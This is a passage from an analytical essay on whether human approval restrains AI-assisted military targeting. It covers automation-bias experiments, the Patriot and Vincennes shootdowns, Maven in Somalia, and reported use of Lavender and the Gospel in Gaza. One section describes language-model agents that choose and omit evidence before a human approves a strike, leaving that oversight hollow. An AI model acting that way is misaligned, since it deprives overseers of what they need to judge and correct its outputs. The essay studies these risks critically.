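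Ramos argues that handing such decisions to machines would be a mistake, but the firefight he cites is weak evidence for this. An experienced leader was on the scene with the power to hold fire, but all the information he had supported firing. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. So the firefight mostly supports giving people better information.

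Ramos's more general argument is stronger. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos limits the argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also predicts that more data and computing power will not enable computers to match soldiers' judgment, but AI is improving too quickly to base a permanent rule on that prediction.

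The operator may also see less than Ramos did. Davidovic imagines a targeting program that identifies objects better than people do. During tests, the staff often distrust it when a legitimate target stands next to something that resembles a school bus. The developers find that the staff make better decisions when the misleading object is hidden, so they remove it from the display. Every step is sensible, but the display now steers the operator towards agreeing with the machine. If a real school bus turned up later, the operator might never see it.

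### Slowing the pace

A person can study only so many targets in a day. If each attack needs a real human decision, a force can carry out fewer attacks, and its commanders have more time to change their minds. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, which is another reason to value these limits.

Armed forces want AI partly to attack faster. According to Human Rights Watch, British forces tested a prototype called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, which was presented as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that people may be unable to keep up. Human Rights Watch notes that the law requires only "feasible" precautions,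 and that what is feasible depends on the time available. But it argues that a force that chose the fast method itself should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse.

A rule requiring human approval does not set the pace of attacks, because a commander can add reviewers or give each one less time. Human involvement did not slow killing much in the past either, since people carried out the colonial wars and genocides themselves. In some situations, delay gets people killed. Davidovic cites Aegis, a ship-defence system that can engage more than 100 targets at once, and a crew under missile attack could not approve them one by one.

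An operator can exercise restraint only if the pace of attacks is limited, for example by a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per reviewer, with exceptions for defence against incoming weapons. A commander or a legislature would have to set that limit, because an operator under pressure cannot.

### A rule that people can follow

A rule that a person must approve each attack is short enough to teach in a minute, and an investigator can ask who gave approval and when. It is much harder to judge whether an organisation has tested its software well enough or trained enough analysts, and officials have more room to claim that it has. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accordingly asks Congress for "a statutory floor on human involvement" in lethal force.

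The UN talks show how vulnerable the broader standards are. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the expert group weakened its September text by removing references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Most of these concern how institutions build and test weapons, but states have not agreed on a binding rule about the operator either.

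The short rule is also less clear than it looks. As Tan notes, there is still no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and "attack" has none either. A log can prove that someone pressed a button but not that they thought about it, and Article 36 itself denies that pressing a button when a computer prompts it amounts to control. If lawmakers add that the person must have enough time, information and understanding, they again have to judge the organisation. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, recommends that the Pentagon stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement process.

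Clarity is a good reason for a narrow minimum rule, such as requiring a named person to approve every attack on people and the military force to keep a record. But clarity is not evidence that the approval does any good.

### If the machine is more accurate

Davidovic argues that if tests showed a weapon making fewer mistakes alone than with a person approving its targets, it would be very hard to justify keeping the person for the sake of safety. David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects well-designed autonomous weapons to make the use of force more ethical. Roff's warning about favouring older weapons supports a similar view, and *Magnifying human confusion*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, illustrates it with an unguided mortar.

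A lower overall accuracy score would not by itself prove that human reviewers make war worse for civilians, because the score may count blocking a lawful attack and attacking a civilian as equal mistakes. Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are lawful and 5 are civilians. Alone, it attacks all of them and makes 5 mistakes. A reviewer who can only refuse blocks 4 of the civilian targets but also 10 of the lawful ones. Together they make 11 mistakes, but they attack one civilian target instead of five. Whether the reviewer did harm depends on what the ten spared targets are. If they are missiles heading for a ship, the crew may die, but if they are parked trucks, the force can usually try again later. Experiments are needed to measure how well real reviewers perform.

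A machine may sometimes be better than a human operator even at sparing civilians. The knowledge argument then fails, provided the machine also does better in situations its testers did not foresee. That will be easier to establish at sea than in a crowded town.

People keep their legal duties however accurate the machine is, but those duties could be a reason to use it. Quéguiner argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons available, but must use the ones they have where practically possible. If that reasoning extends to autonomous weapons, a commander who has judged an attack lawful might be obliged to use the autonomous weapon.

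Clarity is still some reason to require a human decision as long as outsiders cannot check claims about a system's accuracy. An armed force can keep its test results secret, but a court or a parliamentary committee can at least demand to know who approved an attack.

The argument from restraint is stronger, because a more accurate system can still do more harm if it allows more attacks. A force that makes 50 attacks and gets 10 per cent wrong makes 5 wrongful attacks. If better software cuts the error rate to 2 per cent but lets the force make 1,000 attacks, it makes 20 wrongful attacks. This argument supports limiting the number of attacks, whether a person or a machine approves them.

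The moral argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so it also holds when the machine is more accurate than the operator. But its supporters must then accept that some people will die whom the machine would have spared. That may be defensible if the difference in deaths is small and the operator really does weigh each decision, but it is very hard to defend if the difference is large or the operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

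## How often does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

A reviewer protects civilians only by catching the machine's mistakes, and how many they catch depends heavily on what else they can see. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. One reviewer has independent evidence, such as new drone footage that the software never processed, and catches 80% of the errors. Another sees only the data the software used and catches 10%. In either case, a headquarters can add a colleague to check whatever the reviewer approved. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

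| Review | Wrong targets still approved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with independent evidence | 2 |
| Two reviewers, each with independent evidence | 0.4 |
| One reviewer who shares the machine's data | 9 |
| Two reviewers who share the machine's data and miss the same errors | 9 |

A colleague with independent evidence catches 80% of the 2 remaining errors, which leaves 0.4 on average. This estimate holds only if the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same misleading image, the colleague will probably miss the same errors.

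Measured rates vary about as widely as the invented ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that when an AI gave a wrong answer to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, they switched to it in about 8% of trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists misread about 80% of mammograms when software suggested the wrong category. The tasks differ too much for an average to be useful, but the studies help explain why reviewers miss errors. People trust the machine too much, stop paying attention, run out of time, or depend on information that the machine has already selected.

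### Automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Over-reliance peaked among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers worse before further training makes them better, although the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone.

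*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told the participants that the robot's opinions were random.

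When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. The robot disagreed at random, and people's first answers were usually right, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. In those cases accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

These results are alarming, but once the symbol disappeared, people had only their memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Holbrook and colleagues also did not model the task on real targeting. The people who changed their answer had been less sure to begin with. In the laboratory, their confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Deferring to a good adviser when in doubt is sensible, and these participants never learned whether the robot had been right.

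The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, so their errors are harder to excuse. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from software. The suggestions were correct for the first 10, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

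Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate its influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), one of them from Britain's defence laboratory, asked 295 people recruited online to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance, half of which was wrong. Participants followed the AI's wrong guidance on an average of 17.9 of 40 faces. But an earlier group without guidance had classified 67% of faces correctly, which implies about 13 mistakes in 40. On that comparison, wrong guidance added about five mistakes per 40 faces and correct guidance prevented about four, so the AI's help left overall accuracy about the same.

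People also defer to human advisers in this way. When Pearson and colleagues attributed the guidance to a human, participants followed it almost as often, on 16.7 of the 40 faces with wrong guidance. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when 62 US military cadets faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. The cadets had first worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser.

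After an adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. Still, many cadets readily gave up a life-and-death choice they had just made, and they did so about as often with a human adviser as with a robot.

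Two recent experiments come closer to military work. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. They searched sonar scans on which software had circled likely targets. The software's error rates matched those of systems in use. Over several sessions, operators accepted 21% to 27% of the software's false cues and rejected 17% to 22% of its correct ones. They caught most of the false cues, but the software did not make them better at the job. Rested operators found 79% of the targets with or without it.

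The West Point cadets did best. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 of them the aircraft task from the nine-country survey and compared them with 702 civilians from that survey, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the shape of the wings and tail against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 18.2% for civilians. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

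Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training is the likely reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised both the description and whether the advice was right, so the two were unrelated. The cadets believed the description, so an inflated test report would probably have misled them.

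### Attention and time

A more accurate machine leaves its reviewer fewer errors to find. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Smith and colleagues note that sonar operators may search entire sets of scans without encountering a threat, and that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Some also stop after finding one target, or assume that the software has marked every target.

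After about 24 hours awake, the sonar operators still found as many targets as they had when rested, but they were more confident in their false alarms, rating them 2.5 on a five-point scale instead of 2.1. In real missions, commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. A tired operator's confidence is therefore a poorer guide, and a supervisor could easily miss the change because the operator still finds as many targets.

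Faster targeting also leaves reviewers less time to check each target. CSET, a research centre on security and technology in Washington, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported that the corps had cut the time for one step, passing on a target, to under a minute. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the ultimate goal, according to an earlier CSET study, *Building the Tech Coalition*, was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

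If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would handle 50 an hour, with 72 seconds for each. Requiring two people to check every decision would cut that to 36 seconds. Not every tactical decision is an attack. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm that a clear picture shows a tank, but it is not enough to find out whether a building that housed a headquarters last year still does.

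The first day's strikes on Iran averaged about 42 targets an hour, less than a twentieth of the goal. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven also played a part in those strikes. The average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, and staff may have prepared some targets long before the war.

CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but if a force collects and matches data faster without adding reviewers, human judgement becomes the slowest step, and commanders will be tempted to shorten it.

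Haste and inattention also make each other worse. A reviewer who handles 50 nominations an hour from software that gets one in 100 wrong would see an error about every two hours and have 72 seconds to notice it. According to Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), time pressure strengthens automation bias. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) gives the example of a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones during combat. If a drone's software wrongly lists a civilian aircraft as a target, the pilot may approve it in the rush.

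### What the machine has already selected

More time will not help a reviewer if the screen leaves out a fact the reviewer needs. The order in which software presents its results can also affect people's judgments. Pearson and colleagues describe research on fingerprint examiners who review computer-ranked lists of possible matches. The examiners wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those further down. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) say that early decision-support systems in military intelligence narrow the options people perceive before any human review begins.

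In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that a newer kind of software, the *language-model agent*, takes this much further. It is a language model that has tools and a memory and plans its own steps towards a goal. Armed forces are interested in using these agents to fuse intelligence, which means combining drone video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. Older fusion software needs standardised data and goals that programmers set in advance, whereas an agent can work from a plain instruction, such as a commander's request to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage.

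To answer, the agent must make many decisions that analysts used to make. It decides which sensors to consult, which to trust when they conflict, when the evidence is sufficient, and whether to ask a person. If its memory holds an earlier case in which tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a weaker match this time. It also breaks the commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. By the time an analyst sees a recommendation, the agent has already made these choices, and the analyst can't see most of them.

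Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum standard, that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. The purpose of the mission and the evidence that identified the target are the main explanation for a strike. If an AI agent has interpreted the purpose and selected the evidence, the approval of a person who saw only the result explains very little.

Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. She made the final decision, but she made the mistake because the officer left out the video.

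Davidovic considers three objections:

- **People designed and tested the agent.** Davidovic replies that their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike, because the agent revises its plan as circumstances and its memory change.
- **People could supervise the agent as it works.** There is far too much processing for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the first. The person would then be judging whether the software was behaving as expected, and not whether the target was right.
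- **A person still makes the final decision.** Davidovic's answer is the prosecutor's case.

The conclusion is that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to fuse data for lethal attacks under current and foreseeable conditions. But Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and warns that insisting on a final human signature would be "window dressing" that distracts from better safeguards.

The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example also worked from documents that other people had selected and prepared. When an AI agent writes the summary, no person decides what to leave out. An intelligence officer who omits a report can explain why, and a colleague may object before the file reaches the commander. An analyst who receives an agent's summary may have nobody to ask about what is missing.

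Even so, the prosecutor example doesn't fully support Davidovic's argument. It shows that approving a summary is a weak check, but a prosecutor with her own investigator might have found the alibi. An analyst could likewise open the original footage or send a drone to look again. Nobody can follow every step of the agent's work, but a headquarters attacks far fewer objects than its sensors record, so checking only the targets is a smaller job. Omissions would be the hardest errors to catch, because the analyst has to guess what might be missing.

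Davidovic's argument is also a prediction about how people will perform, and nobody seems to have tested it with analysts and real agents. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have progressed with such systems, although the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

In two well-known cases, American air defences shot down the wrong aircraft while people were present and able to intervene. The people involved overruled the machine in 1988 and deferred to it in 2003.

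On the third day of the Iraq War, a Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A week and a half later, a Patriot shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* reports that people were supervising the system but deferred to its analysis. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time of the first shooting, so they fired at incoming threats unless someone overrode them. Two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war hit allied aircraft.

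Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the batteries were sent to Iraq in the expectation of heavy missile attacks, which would leave people little time to decide. Commanders therefore chose the automatic mode. But that mode alone cannot explain both shootings, because the F-18 was hit after the Army had introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense.

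*Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley, attributes the shootings to a mixture of human and machine failures. Hawley, who worked on the Patriot for decades, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect "fully automated" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017). The crew's authority to intervene is of little use if they don't know when to intervene.

According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, Army assessors traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders had made years earlier. Horowitz and Kahn likewise mention an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. To depart from that practice, a crew would have had to trust its own judgement over the machine's output, within seconds and against its training.

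The USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the Aegis defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. If so, the human decision caused the deaths, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented them.

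Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) gives the machine a larger role and includes the *Vincennes* among military accidents that flaws in software acquisition and development contributed to. The two accounts are compatible, because a system can hold the right information and still present it so that a frightened crew misreads it.

The sonar operators dismissed about a fifth of the software's correct cues, which suggests that such rejections are not confined to emergencies. Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials. That figure is less informative, because it appears to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. Training reviewers to distrust the machine could therefore cause some errors while preventing others, and an armed force has to measure both.

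### What has improved review

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. West Point cadets outperformed civilians and experienced radiologists outperformed novices, but neither study assigned people to training at random. Interfaces have been tested in more controlled experiments, mostly outside the armed forces. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people planning healthy meals relied less on bad advice when the interface encouraged them to reason for themselves. Such interfaces can make people think before they see the AI's suggestion, or show the suggestion only on request. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), a study of face matching, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that people over-rely on the AI less if they decide first.

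Deciding before hearing the machine's answer seems to protect a reviewer mainly when they have evidence to support their decision. Participants in the drone simulation decided before they heard from the robot, and most still changed their decisions when it disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, but they rarely switched to a wrong answer. One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while the people in the simulation had nothing to check.

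Having the machine explain its output is a less reliable remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demanding to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

None of these experiments gave reviewers a separate source of evidence, such as a second sensor, so the large advantage of independent evidence in the invented example is plausible but untested. Such evidence may matter more than any change to the display.

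Reviewers also work under orders, which experiments on individuals leave out. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to organisations as well as to users and technical design. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff at a headquarters might be required by its standard procedures to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained analyst who followed those procedures could approve the wrong targets, and the fault would lie with the commanders who set the procedures.

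## Did human approval restrain AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and Gaza?

American forces in Somalia and Israeli forces in Gaza used software to find targets while people kept the authority to approve attacks. The evidence from Somalia consists mostly of strike counts, while the evidence from Gaza is largely testimony from anonymous officers, which the Israeli military disputes.

In either war, civilians may have died because the software proposed the wrong target, because a reviewer approved it after only a brief look, or because commanders had decided in advance to accept the deaths. These causes need different remedies, since even a careful reviewer will approve a target that the orders allow.

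### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, and the news site The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image recognition arrived there. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, dates the arrival to December 2017, relying on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The companion article was The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises its figures:

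| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum documented civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven's purpose was to find more targets and attack them sooner, so if it worked as intended, the number of strikes would be expected to rise.

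The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, and four more harmful strikes would have raised that share to 1 in 5. The minimum death counts also seem to include some weakly sourced reports. They total 104 for these four years, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived tally of the whole campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of 91 from better-supported incidents alone. US forces had confirmed five deaths.

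The main difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed looser rules of engagement for fatal misidentifications in Somalia. US Africa Command rejected Amnesty's findings.

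The two changes let officers approve strikes on less evidence and let more junior officers approve them. If these changes explain the rise in deaths, a stricter approval rule would have saved lives, and Maven may have mattered little.

Separating the two explanations would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Researchers can't do this because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. The military may not have the necessary records either. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. If the military doesn't have these records, it cannot tell from its past strikes whether the software makes its attacks more or less dangerous to civilians.

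Shabibi is therefore right that the Somali data contain no evidence that AI reduced harm, but the data don't show that AI increased harm either. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali data don't support that claim.

Manson reports that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The early accuracy figures therefore don't establish whether human approval restrained targeting in Somalia.

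In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

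If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly found a vehicle, but a person with the authority to hold fire made or accepted the mistaken judgement that it was hostile. Requiring human approval for each attack would not have changed the outcome. The people inside might have been saved if the commander had been required to obtain evidence about them and had time to do so.

### Lavender and the Gospel

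Much more testimony is available about Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They described Lavender, which rates people. Another system, Habsora (“the Gospel”), lists buildings and other structures.

Lavender learns from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for the same features in the rest of Gaza's population. The officers said it gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

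Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the software uses "positive unlabeled learning", which trains an algorithm on some identified examples and many people whose status nobody has confirmed. A high score therefore shows that someone resembles the examples, but not that the person has fought.

According to Abraham's sources, the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

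The sources said the remaining identity check for alleged junior militants was whether the target was male. One officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, often listening to a voice, and described having "zero added value as a human". Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted a targeting officer when they entered their family homes. The officer then marked the house for bombing, subject to a check on the expected number of civilian deaths.

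The army had set in advance how many civilians an attack was allowed to kill. One source said the limit for an attack on a junior militant was 20, and another said 15. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. The limit for senior commanders was far higher. A source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in the attack on Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade.

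The Gospel is less well documented. Current and former intelligence officials said in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* that the system could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than before. The targets reportedly included the homes of suspected militants and "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which officials said the army attacked to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

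### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people cleared for attack. It said analysts must verify each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each target. The IDF also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

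The IDF's denial that such a predictive tool exists is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch concludes that this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The lecturer also said that people make the final decisions, which is consistent with both the IDF's and the officers' accounts.

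It is harder to establish how carefully people reviewed the targets. The IDF's account of its directives and the officers' accounts of their own practice could both be accurate if staff ignored the directives or commanders waived them. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own practice, and the army has not published approval records that would confirm or refute it. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools.

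Abraham's sources also differ about timing. They date the general approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, but one, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how many of the war's early deaths followed from a Lavender score.

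### What a stricter approval rule could have changed

If the officers' account is broadly right, the machine made many errors. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and errors are more likely at a lower threshold. The sample also tested only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas. B. said that most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and checking affiliation would not reveal who was carrying the phone at the time of the attack.

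An analyst who had to examine the raw intelligence could have caught some of these errors, including people who shared a militant's name. The check that the target was male would miss these people if they were men. But a source who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had trained it partly on data about civil defence workers, using a loose definition of "Hamas operative". An analyst who applied that definition would have confirmed the same people, however long the review took.

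A stricter rule would most directly address cursory review, but the IDF says it already required analysts to verify every target independently. If analysts didn't do so, repeating the requirement would have achieved little. Someone would have had to inspect their work and stop attacks that lacked a proper review.

Enforcing a longer review would also have slowed the campaign. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. The army would have had to wait, find more analysts or attack fewer people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and a longer mandatory review would not remove that pressure.

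B. also defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. More human judgement would not necessarily have meant more restraint, since grieving reviewers with more time might have approved much the same list.

**Permissive policy** probably had the largest effect on the number of deaths, because the casualty limits allowed civilian deaths even when Lavender had correctly identified a militant. Suppose a force bombs 100 marked people at home, each with five civilians in the house, and 10 of the 100 are not militants. The attacks kill 510 civilians. A perfect reviewer would refuse the 10 mistaken attacks and save 60 people, but the other 90 attacks would still kill 450 civilians. If commanders instead forbade any attack that would kill a bystander, at most the 10 misidentified people would die, even with careless reviewers.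 The figure of five bystanders is invented, but it is well below the reported limits of 15 and 20.

An approval rule can restrain such a policy if it makes permission harder to obtain as expected harm rises. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, officers could accept about 15 civilian deaths for any suspected junior militant, with no individual assessment. People still approved each attack, but under the reported practice they did not have to judge whether it was proportionate.

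### If the harm was deliberate

On another reading, targeting in Gaza worked as its commanders intended. "Everything is intentional," one source told +972 Magazine, adding that the army knew exactly how much collateral damage to expect in every home. On 9 October, the IDF's spokesman said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". By the IDF's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. Suchman similarly reads the reporting on the Gospel as describing a policy that authorized the bombing of densely populated areas.

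If so, better operators and procedures would not have protected civilians unless the orders had also changed. A source from earlier campaigns said that officers were asked to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. A reviewer with ample time and evidence could honestly confirm such a link, and the strike would still destroy the tower. The IDF maintains that these attacks had legitimate military targets.

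This reading is persuasive for the power targets and the casualty limits, but it leaves out how much the policy on junior militants depended on the software. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked them and did not know who they were. The older vetting process, in which an officer cross-checked the evidence and located each person, could handle a few dozen senior figures. Whatever its commanders wanted, the army could not have attacked thousands of junior suspects so quickly if it had vetted each one this way.

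People below senior command also made some consequential choices. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision, and he said that such decisions were not made at high levels. A rule reserving them for higher command could have prevented this one.

The commanders who wanted more targets also controlled the approval process, and by the officers' account they relaxed it within weeks. A strict rule could have restrained them only if someone outside their chain of command had the power to enforce it. Abraham's sources say the mass attacks on junior militants ended partly because of American pressure, and E. said the army mainly wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

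## Why did the targeting process fail to prevent the strike on the Minab school?

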